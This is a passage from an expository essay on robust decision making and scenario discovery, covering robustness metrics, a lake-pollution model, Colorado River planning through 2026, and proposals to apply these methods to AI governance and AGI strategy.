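A box also fits poorly when failure depends on how inputs combine. Suppose a water plan fails whenever demand grows faster than supply, and analysts sample both growth rates evenly over the same range. The largest box containing nothing but failures covers the upper half of the demand range and the lower half of the supply range, and it holds only half of the failures. A condition on a single new input, demand growth minus supply growth, would capture them all. Analysts can construct such combinations with principal component analysis, which in effect rotates the axes before PRIM starts cutting. However, a condition may then refer to a weighted mixture of inputs with no obvious meaning.

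More recent work has added ways to control the search. *Using Constraints to Discover Sparse and Alternative Subgroup Descriptions* (2024) limits how many inputs a description may use and looks for different descriptions of much the same cases, which could show a planner that the data support more than one explanation. *Scenario Discovery for Urban Planning* discusses choosing new model runs in the regions where more data would help most, which is useful when each run is slow.

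Analysts using any of these techniques must decide for themselves what counts as failure. In 2003 the team set the threshold at a regret of 2 points, so a regret of 1.9 would have been a success, and regrets of 2.1 and 8 would have counted equally as failures. Some of the false alarms in a box may be runs that nearly failed, and moving the threshold would turn them into failures and could change the box. Density is not a probability of failure, because it counts every sampled run equally.

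### Whether the scenarios help people decide

Parker, Srinivasan and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating simulation-derived scenarios for effective decision support*, tested the results of scenario discovery on people through two behavioural experiments and interviews with experts. Participants in the experiments liked the gains in accuracy and simplicity from rotating the inputs, but mainly when the combined inputs were similar in kind. For example, they would more readily accept demand growth minus supply growth than a mixture of rainfall and interest rates.

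The experts found traditional scenarios easier to understand and most useful for working out the scope of a problem. They thought computer-derived scenarios contained more relevant information and were more useful for understanding trade-offs and choosing among options.

This is encouraging for RDM, which uses scenarios to compare strategies. But Parker and colleagues measured what people preferred and thought useful. People can prefer an analysis that doesn't improve their decisions, so the study supports RDM's approach to communication more than the claim that robust strategies are the right choice.

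### Robust and optimal plans for a lake

In *Managing the Risk of Uncertain Threshold Responses*, Lempert and Collins (2007) compared maximising expected utility with following the precautionary principle (roughly, holding back from actions that might cause grave harm) and with three versions of robustness. Their example was an imagined town beside a clear lake. Development brings the town income but also adds phosphorus to the lake, and above some unknown level of phosphorus the water turns cloudy, perhaps permanently.

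ENGS 199.20's *Lab 4* (2025), a university course exercise, rebuilds their model. In its standard settings,

next year's phosphorus = 0.2 × this year's phosphorus + natural inflow + the town's pollution,

with another 0.25 from recycling within the lake once phosphorus has passed the threshold. Natural inflow averages 0.1. The town gains 1 unit of utility for each unit of pollution it allows and loses 10 in every year that the lake is cloudy.

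The best estimate puts the threshold at about 0.8, though it could lie anywhere from 0.3 to 0.9. A town with complete confidence in that estimate should choose Strategy A, which starts with pollution of 0.31 a year and adjusts as the town learns more. The lake starts at 0.125, so after a year of average inflow it stands at 0.025 + 0.1 + 0.31 = 0.435. That level is safe if the estimate is right, but if the threshold is 0.3, the lake has crossed it before the town has learned anything. Stopping all pollution would then not bring the lake back below the threshold, because recycling and natural inflow alone would hold it at about (0.25 + 0.1) ÷ 0.8 = 0.44.

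The exercise compares Strategy A with a cautious Strategy G, which starts at 0.01. When the threshold is 0.9, A is worth 15.2 and G 7.3, so the regret of choosing G is 8. When the threshold is 0.3, A is worth −310.8 and G −17.4, so the regret of choosing A is 293. These figures illustrate the model but are not the 2007 results, which the exercise failed to fully reproduce.

If those were the only two possibilities, G would be the better choice for anyone who gave the low threshold a probability of more than 8 ÷ (8 + 293), or about 2.7 per cent. McInerney, Lempert and Keller (2012), in *What are robust strategies in the face of uncertain climate threshold responses?*, described robustness in climate policy as accepting a small loss in expected performance for a large gain in the worst cases, and G fits that description.

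Yet, as with Safety Valve, a conventional analyst who doubted the best estimate could make the same choice. One of Lempert and Collins's robustness rules weights a strategy's expected regret under the best estimate by *z*, the confidence people have in that estimate, and its regret under the worst alternative by 1 − *z*. In the exercise both strategies face the same bad case, so the rule ranks them exactly as expected utility would with probabilities *z* and 1 − *z*. The rule and expected utility can rank strategies differently when each strategy has its own worst case, because the rule then applies different probabilities to each one.

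Lempert and Collins found that their other two versions of robustness, doing acceptably well over a wide range of futures and keeping options open, led to similar strategies. They concluded that robust strategies may be preferable to optimal ones when the uncertainty is deep enough and the set of available options is rich enough. The second condition matters because a town that could choose only between A and G would have to give up about half of A's gains in the good case to be safe, while a town with more options might be able to give up less.

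### Rival measures of robustness

The similar answers on the lake did not hold in general. Herman and colleagues (2015), in *How Should Robustness Be Defined for Water Systems Planning under Change?*, studied water supply for a group of cities in North Carolina. They varied how analysts generate the candidate plans, sample the futures, measure robustness and identify the important uncertainties. These choices led to substantially different plans, so a utility that asks its analysts for "the robust plan" leaves much of the decision to them. Some common choices also had undesirable effects on the ranking of plans.

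McPhail, Maier and colleagues explained in *Robustness Metrics* (2018) why measures of robustness disagree. Each measure depends on three choices: whether to use raw performance, regret or a pass mark; which futures to count, from only the worst to all of them; and how to combine the results into one number. McPhail and colleagues then used ten measures to rank plans for Adelaide's water supply (72 plans, 125 futures), Lake Como in Italy (19 plans, 28 futures) and the Waas, a hypothetical Dutch river (11 plans, 3,000 futures). For each pair of measures, they counted how often both agreed on which of two plans was better. Agreement ranged from 6 to 100 per cent.

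| Measures compared | Adelaide, supply | Como, flooding | Como, irrigation | Waas, damage | Waas, casualties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average performance and minimax regret | 95% | 95% | 94% | 100% | 89% |
| Best worst case and minimax regret | 46% | 98% | 90% | 98% | 89% |
| Best worst case and average performance | 41% | 95% | 90% | 98% | 100% |
| Minimax regret and undesirable deviations | 63% | 97% | 6% | 87% | 89% |

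Some of the disagreement arose because many of the Adelaide plans had a reliability of zero in the worst future, so a rule based only on the worst case ranked them equally. The "undesirable deviations" measure adds up how far a plan falls below its own median performance. A plan that does equally badly in every future therefore gets a perfect score, so the measure reflects steadiness and is a poor guide to which plan to build.

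Average performance, in the top row, gives every future equal weight, as an optimiser with no reason to favour any future might do. It agreed with minimax regret on at least 89 per cent of pairs in every case, so switching from averaging to minimax regret changed the ranking less than switching between some of the measures called robustness measures. High agreement over pairs does not guarantee the same top-ranked option, and equal weighting is very different from planning for one expected future. Still, the figures give little reason to think that the choice between robustness and expected performance always matters most.

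The comparison of rankings leaves out the measure that RDM analysts use most often, a form of the domain criterion, which counts the futures in which a plan reaches a pass mark. Its weakness is that the ranking can change with the pass mark. In the invented water utility example, the Staged plan scored 8 in all three futures. With a pass mark of 8, it succeeds in all three, while each of its rivals succeeds in only one. If the mark rises to 9, Staged succeeds in none and each rival still succeeds in one, so the most robust plan becomes the least robust.

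In his 2019 chapter, Lempert accepts that no criterion is best in all circumstances and treats the choice of criterion as part of framing the problem. The parties must then agree on the minimum performance a plan has to achieve. Herman and colleagues recommend searching widely for plans and carefully asking stakeholders what minimum performance they need on several objectives at once. This threshold is easiest to defend when it comes from outside the analysis, such as a city's need to meet its water demand, and when the parties agree on it before they see which plans it favours.

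## Use in water, energy and AI policy up to 2026

One of the most extensive uses of RDM concerns the Colorado River, whose users hold legal rights to more water than it usually carries. The river supplies nearly 40 million people and more than 4.5 million acres of farmland in seven American states. A 1922 compact divides 15 million acre-feet a year (an acre-foot covers an acre to a depth of one foot) equally between the states of the Upper Basin and those of the Lower Basin, and a 1944 treaty gives Mexico another 1.5 million. But the natural flow at Lees Ferry, near the boundary between the two basins, averaged only 14.6 million acre-feet a year from 1906 to 2024 and 12.4 million from 2000 to 2024, according to the Bureau of Reclamation's *Approach to Hydrologic Uncertainty* (2026).

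### The Colorado River Basin Study

In 2010 the Bureau of Reclamation and the seven Colorado River basin states began a study of the basin's water supply and demand up to 2060. Reclamation is the federal agency that manages the river with the states and Mexico. RAND first tried robust decision making (RDM) on the problem in a pilot. Reclamation then adopted it for the parts of the study that dealt with weaknesses in the water system and ways to address them, and published the results in 2012.

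The analysts combined 1,959 streamflow sequences with six demand scenarios and two reservoir operation scenarios to produce 23,508 futures. Some of the sequences came from the measured record, some from reconstructions of earlier centuries and some from climate models. Reclamation's planning model simulated the river and 12 reservoirs month by month in each future. The analysts looked for weaknesses mainly in meeting two goals. The Upper Basin should pass on at least 7.5 million acre-feet a year, averaged over ten years, and the surface of Lake Mead, the reservoir behind Hoover Dam, should stay above 1,000 feet.

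Under existing management, the Lower Basin was vulnerable when long-term flow averaged less than 15 million acre-feet a year and flow also averaged less than 13 million during an eight-year drought. In the futures drawn from climate models, all at least 2°F warmer than the past, these conditions corresponded to precipitation below 105 per cent of its historical average. Rain and snow would have to increase by about 5 per cent to make up for the warming.

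The river's flow since 2000 already meets these conditions. It averaged 12.4 million acre-feet a year over 25 years, well under 15 million. At least one eight-year stretch must have averaged below 13 million, because three stretches at 13 million would total 312 million acre-feet, and the river carried only about 310 million in all 25 years. The Upper Basin's main weakness, by contrast, appeared only in futures where the climate reduced the flow below anything in the historical record.

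Stakeholders then assembled four portfolios of remedies, including conservation in cities and on farms, wastewater reuse and desalination.

| Portfolio | Contents | Performance when supply declines |
|---|---|---|
| A, Inclusive | Everything in B or C | With B, the fewest years of critically low Lake Mead; $5.5–7.5 billion a year |
| B, Reliability | Options chosen for dependable supply | As for A |
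| C, Environmental | Options chosen for environmental performance | More low years than A or B; $4.75–5.25 billion a year |
| D, Common | Only what B and C share | Limited cost, but also limited protection |

Each portfolio was an adaptive strategy. Each year, a simulated manager checked the levels of Lake Mead and Lake Powell and the previous five years of flow, and started the next most cost-effective project when these fell below set thresholds. This approach did better across the range of futures than doing nothing or building everything at once, though the manager still built too little in some of the driest futures and too much in some of the wettest. The basin's managers went on to develop the low-regret options, a modest step but the one the analysis best supported.

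In a 2015 follow-up, Bloom examined how quickly a planner would recognise which future was occurring. In his example, a planner in 2012 sees a 50 per cent chance of declining supply, a 25 per cent chance of severe decline and a 25 per cent chance of anything else. The river then runs near its historical average until 2020 before declining to the severe level. By 2040 the planner has ruled out "anything else" but still cannot be sure that the decline is the severe one. Bloom also found that if severe decline was about 30 per cent likely, the study's remedies would probably be insufficient and the basin would need more drastic ones, such as water markets and new pricing. As in 2003, probabilities were introduced at the end of the analysis, when they could settle a specific choice.

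### New operating rules after 2026

The main rules for operating Lake Powell and Lake Mead expire at the end of 2026. The Bureau of Reclamation's *DMDU Overview and Approach* (2026), an appendix to the draft environmental impact statement of January 2026, explains how the agency compared possible replacements. Its analysts tested each alternative in 1,200 futures, which combined 400 flow sequences with three sets of starting reservoir levels. With specialists in subjects from hydropower to fish, they set performance goals for 17 resources and ranked the alternatives by the percentage of futures in which each met a goal. They then used PRIM to find the flow conditions that best separated success from failure.

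Under an alternative called Supply Driven, Lake Powell is likely to fall below 3,500 feet, ten feet above the minimum for generating power, if flow averages less than 11.9 million acre-feet a year over ten years. From 2012 to 2021, flow averaged 11.8 million. This RDM result is persuasive because a repeat of those years would be enough to put the lake at risk, so people can see the problem without agreeing on a probability.

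The percentages need more careful interpretation because they depend on how Reclamation chose its flow sequences. It took 200 from three existing collections, then used an algorithm to add 200 more that differed as much as possible from those already chosen. Before the last selection, it discarded 996 of 5,600 candidates because it considered their high flows doubtful. At least half of the final sequences contain worse droughts, over periods of two to 20 years, than any in the record since 1906.

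That is a sensible way to look for weaknesses, and Reclamation tells readers to use the percentages to rank the alternatives, not as chances of success. But the ranking can also depend on the mix of futures. Suppose one plan succeeds in 80 per cent of dry futures and 80 per cent of wet ones, while another succeeds in 60 and 95 per cent. The first plan ranks higher if half the futures are dry (80 per cent against 77.5), but the second ranks higher if a third are dry (about 83 per cent against 80).

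Reclamation also put a version of the analysis on a public website in 2023. By November 2025, 791 people had registered and users had created 356 operating strategies. Work with the tool shaped parts of two alternatives in the draft. This is good evidence that the method influenced the options themselves as well as how officials described them.

A coalition comment published by Audubon (2026) welcomed the draft's DMDU framework for dropping the assumption that the river would soon recover. Aspen Journalism reported that some experts and water managers thought the draft's proposed cuts were too small under some scenarios and its flow estimates too high for a changing climate.

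Reclamation's analysts used DMDU again for the final statement, with 400 flow sequences (RiverWare abstract, 2026). The decision followed on 21 August 2026, although the parties had not reached consensus on long-term operations (Bureau of Reclamation, *Colorado River Post-2026 Operations*). The government issued rules only for 2027 and 2028, within a ten-year framework for developing later rules. Both reservoirs had hit record lows in the preceding weeks (U.S. Department of the Interior, *Interior Department Finalizes Plans for 2027-2028 Colorado River Operations*, 2026).

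This result is disappointing for a method whose advocates hope people can agree on a plan without agreeing on a forecast. But the states were negotiating over who should take the cuts, which no set of futures can settle. The analysis could show each party what it would lose under a proposal, which may even have hardened some positions.

### Agencies that used it, and what they gained

The Water Utility Climate Alliance, a group of ten large American utilities, recommends methods for decision making under deep uncertainty as best practice. The use of these methods is easy to document, but evidence of their benefit is harder to find, and the most detailed examples come from the developers of robust decision making.

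*Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes RAND's work for the Inland Empire Utilities Agency in southern California. The agency's 2005 water plan did not account for climate change. RAND tested it in 200 futures and found that it cost at least 20 per cent more than expected in about 120 of them. The main danger was a combination of precipitation at least 10 per cent lower, a drop of at least 3 per cent in the share of it that reached the aquifers, and a larger than expected effect of climate on imported water. Reviewing the same plan every five years, and correcting it if the gap between supply and demand grew too large, cut the number of high-cost futures to about 30. The agency chose a version with extra recycling and groundwater storage, which cut the number to 25.

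The fall from 120 to 25 is a simulation result. It shows that the revised plan was better if the model and its range of futures were reasonable, and that most of the gain came from making the plan adaptive. Showing that the region ended up with cheaper or more reliable water would require comparing its results with those of similar agencies during the droughts that followed.

RAND also analysed federal terrorism insurance, which Congress debated renewing in 2007. The Treasury and the Congressional Budget Office expected the programme to cost taxpayers money, but they had assumed that Congress would pay nothing to uninsured property owners after a large attack. RAND varied 17 inputs over thousands of runs. The results depended most on the chance of an attack causing more than $40 billion in losses and the share of uninsured losses that Congress would cover. The programme saved taxpayers money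 over most of the range, and almost any assumption about compensation other than zero would have reversed the agencies' conclusion. Congress renewed the programme. Lempert and colleagues say the analysis contributed significantly to the debate, though Congress might have renewed it anyway.

In energy, Mangin and colleagues (2025) studied state support for nuclear power in the United Kingdom. Molina-Perez (2016) used RDM to test seven policies for spreading clean energy technology, some of them using the international Green Climate Fund, in 3,600 futures that combined 12 climate responses with 300 sets of assumptions about technology. An international carbon tax could move the world away from fossil fuels, but in many futures too slowly to meet the Paris climate goals. No single policy was robust, so he worked out rules for starting with separate national carbon taxes and moving to broader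 cooperation as conditions required. In most futures where clean technology transferred poorly to emerging economies, no policy met both the cost and climate targets.

### Wider participation and models built with generative AI

Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, makes a broader case for these methods. The Great Acceleration is the rapid growth since about 1950 in human activity and its effects on the planet. Lempert thinks some transformation of society is now inevitable, and that experts who offer predictions in such conditions can lose the public's trust. He proposes that experts use several models, plan to learn, and work out robust solutions with the people affected. He hopes this can repair communication between experts, officials and the public. On the Colorado River, this approach gave hundreds of people access to the same analysis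 but did not produce an agreement.

One practical obstacle is the work of turning people's descriptions of a problem into a working model. Pei, Lipovetzky and colleagues (2026) used ChatGPT 5.2 Instant to help with this in four steps, from a plain-language description to a Python program that runs in the EMA Workbench. They tried it on the polluted lake, a standard test problem, and on a wind-power producer bidding in an electricity market. Both programs were acceptable after a few rounds of human checking and correction.

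The lake problem is the weaker test, because a standard program for it is publicly available and may have been in the language model's training data. Pei and colleagues chose the electricity problem partly for that reason. Both problems were hypothetical, so the experiments did not test whether real stakeholders would recognise their own concerns in the models. Easier model-building would still help RDM, since analysts could build several rival models of one problem. But if they generate all of them with the same language model, the rival models may have the same gaps.

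### Proposals for AI strategy

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide variety of tasks. Mitre and Predd recall in *On the Geopolitics of AGI* that a decade ago few people believed it would arrive in their lifetimes. Policymakers now have to consider that it may come soon.

This supports planning that does not rely on a single forecast. It also shows the risk of narrow ensembles, because analysts who built theirs on the older belief could have run thousands of futures without including the one that policymakers now worry about.

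Posts on an online forum have proposed using DMDU for AI governance since the early 2020s. One writer suggested simulating governments, companies, civil society groups and users as separate agents, each with its own rules of behaviour. An algorithm would search for combinations of policies that work well in the futures where existing policies fail, and analysts would then test those combinations in tens of thousands of other futures. The same writer called expected utility useless without known probabilities. RDM's founders never made so strong a claim, and they bring in probabilities late in the analysis.

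A 2026 post set out a more practical plan for open-source software, possibly with a consultancy to adapt it to each think tank. The software would test plans against events such as a Chinese blockade of Taiwan, and each think tank would prepare responses for the cases where its plan fails. According to the post, there was no major obstacle to applying a proven method to a new field, but organisations sharing one model could all fail in the same way. Its author had seen many AI scenarios and probabilistic forecasts but no computational exploratory modelling, and no published study appears to have filled that gap by December 2026.

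Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, uses RDM to criticise the safety policies of AI companies, which focus on preventing disasters and include little on how organisations should respond together if prevention fails. He proposes a public registry in which developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and agencies file plans for a common set of scenarios, stating what would trigger action and what they would do. The registry would show where plans conflict or leave gaps. It resembles the stress-testing part of RDM, but uses written commitments instead of a simulation.

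### RAND's own papers on advanced AI

RAND has published a good deal on AGI. Mitre and Predd explain that RAND's research initiative treats AGI as a credible possibility without committing to a date. None of the papers below is based on an ensemble of model runs, although RAND researchers developed the method for using one.

*How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025) describes eight futures. The three that geopolitic.ro (2025) summarises are one in which decentralised development strengthens America's rivals, one in which centralised development strengthens America, and one in which the world halts development after a large AI malfunction. This is traditional scenario planning, which can widen a reader's view of what might happen but does not identify the conditions under which a particular policy fails.

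Frelinger and Mueller's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026) comes closer to RDM in its aim. They want the United States to avoid strategic disaster on the way to AGI, whatever course the technology takes, and to keep as many long-term options open as possible. Their strategy would make the AI industry more resilient and develop defences against rivals' AI-enabled forces. They argue, partly by analogy with the measures that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry, that the strategy is robust.

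In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) argues that resilience to AI accidents can be a competitive advantage. He describes four futures, ranging from one where AI's benefits far exceed its costs to one where the costs are near catastrophic. In a notional calculation, a country that gets advanced AI late but has 5 per cent lower costs eventually overtakes the country that got it first.

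How long that takes depends heavily on the size of the costs. Suppose both countries gain a benefit *b* each year, the leader bears a cost *c*, the follower's cost is lower by a fraction *a*, and the follower starts *T* years late. If *c* is less than *b*, the follower draws level after

*t* = *T* × (*b* − (1 − *a*)*c*) ÷ (*ac*)

years, counted from the leader's start. The table gives the results for a two-year delay.

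| Leader's costs as a share of benefits | Follower's costs 5% lower | Follower's costs 20% lower |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 362 years | 92 years |
| 50% | 42 years | 12 years |
| 90% | 6.4 years | 3.1 years |

Jackson's claim holds where costs nearly cancel the benefits, as in the second of his futures, and he accepts that resilience matters less when costs are small. A 5 per cent advantage is of little use to a competitor that must wait 42 years to benefit from it. He also assumes that the follower bears no costs until it adopts the technology, although in his worse futures accidents spread across borders. Readers can learn more about where the argument holds from even six cases than from one curve. An RDM study would vary these assumptions and many others.

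### An AI policy question in XLRM terms

In this invented example, a government is deciding whether developers should give defenders early access to any new model that is good at finding software flaws.

| Letter | In this illustration |
|---|---|
| X | How fast rivals match the model; how long defenders need to fix the flaws; how often tests miss a dangerous ability |
| L | The length of early access; money for repairs; a rule for extending the delay |
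| R | A model of developers, attackers, defenders and foreign competitors |
| M | Damage from attacks; benefits lost through delay; market share lost to rivals |

Let *d* be the months of early access, *g* the months until a rival releases an equally capable model, and *p* the months defenders need to make repairs. Attackers get the capability after *d* or *g* months, whichever is shorter, so the policy fails if either is less than *p*. If defenders need six months and a rival needs four, the policy fails however long early access lasts, and the government should work on speeding up repairs instead. With a dozen more inputs, the conditions for failure would be harder to see, and scenario discovery would be worth the effort.

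### Where AI differs from a river

Reclamation and the states started with a simulation they already used for planning and a century of measured flows, but AI strategists have no accepted model of how capabilities, companies and governments affect one another. Advocates of exploratory modelling can reply that Bankes designed it for such cases, and that analysts can run several rival models and keep any future that the evidence does not rule out. But with enough unfavourable futures, every plan fails in at least one, and the analysts may end up with a list of weaknesses and no robust strategy. A government could still use that list to decide which facts to find out first.

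Rivals pose a different kind of problem because they can react to the policy. Reclamation's choice of rule does not cause low flow, but in the illustration a rival might speed up on learning that American developers must wait. Then *g* depends on *d* and no longer belongs under X. Analysts can move rivals' behaviour into the model and vary it, so that rivals race in some futures, copy the rule in others and ignore it in others. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) offers one source of such behaviour in a series of game-theory models of the race to AGI. Root finds that shared catastrophic risks could create conditions for cooperation. The players in his models choose strategically, whereas real governments may misread each other, so a good ensemble would include both kinds of behaviour.

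Adaptive strategies also need warning signs that arrive in time. Bloom's planner could not identify the severe decline after 28 years of watching a river that many agencies measure. AI companies and governments have reasons to hide what they know, and the 2026 forum proposal concedes that a signpost may become visible only when it is time to act. It recommends preparing for many contingencies in advance, which is expensive because most will never happen. Mengesha adds that false alarms destroy credibility, missed warnings let harm build up, and each organisation would prefer others to pay for preparedness. He suggests bonds that organisations forfeit if they fail to act on their own triggers. These bonds might make promises more credible, but they would not make warnings come sooner.

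Irreversible losses are the hardest case for RDM because analysts can revise a plan after a simulated catastrophe, but a society may be unable to revise anything after a real one. Counting the futures in which a plan meets its goals makes this worse, since a narrow miss and human extinction each count as one failure. Analysts can set a separate limit for irreversible harm and look first for strategies that stay within it. They would then face Savage's objection to judging acts by their worst outcome, because almost any policy, including delay, could lead to some imaginable disaster. A precaution that requires only a small sacrifice is worth taking even if the disaster is unlikely, as with the town and its lake. One that requires a large sacrifice, such as giving up a lead in AI, depends on some judgement of how likely the disaster is, and people will disagree about that for the same reasons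 they disagreed about the forecast.
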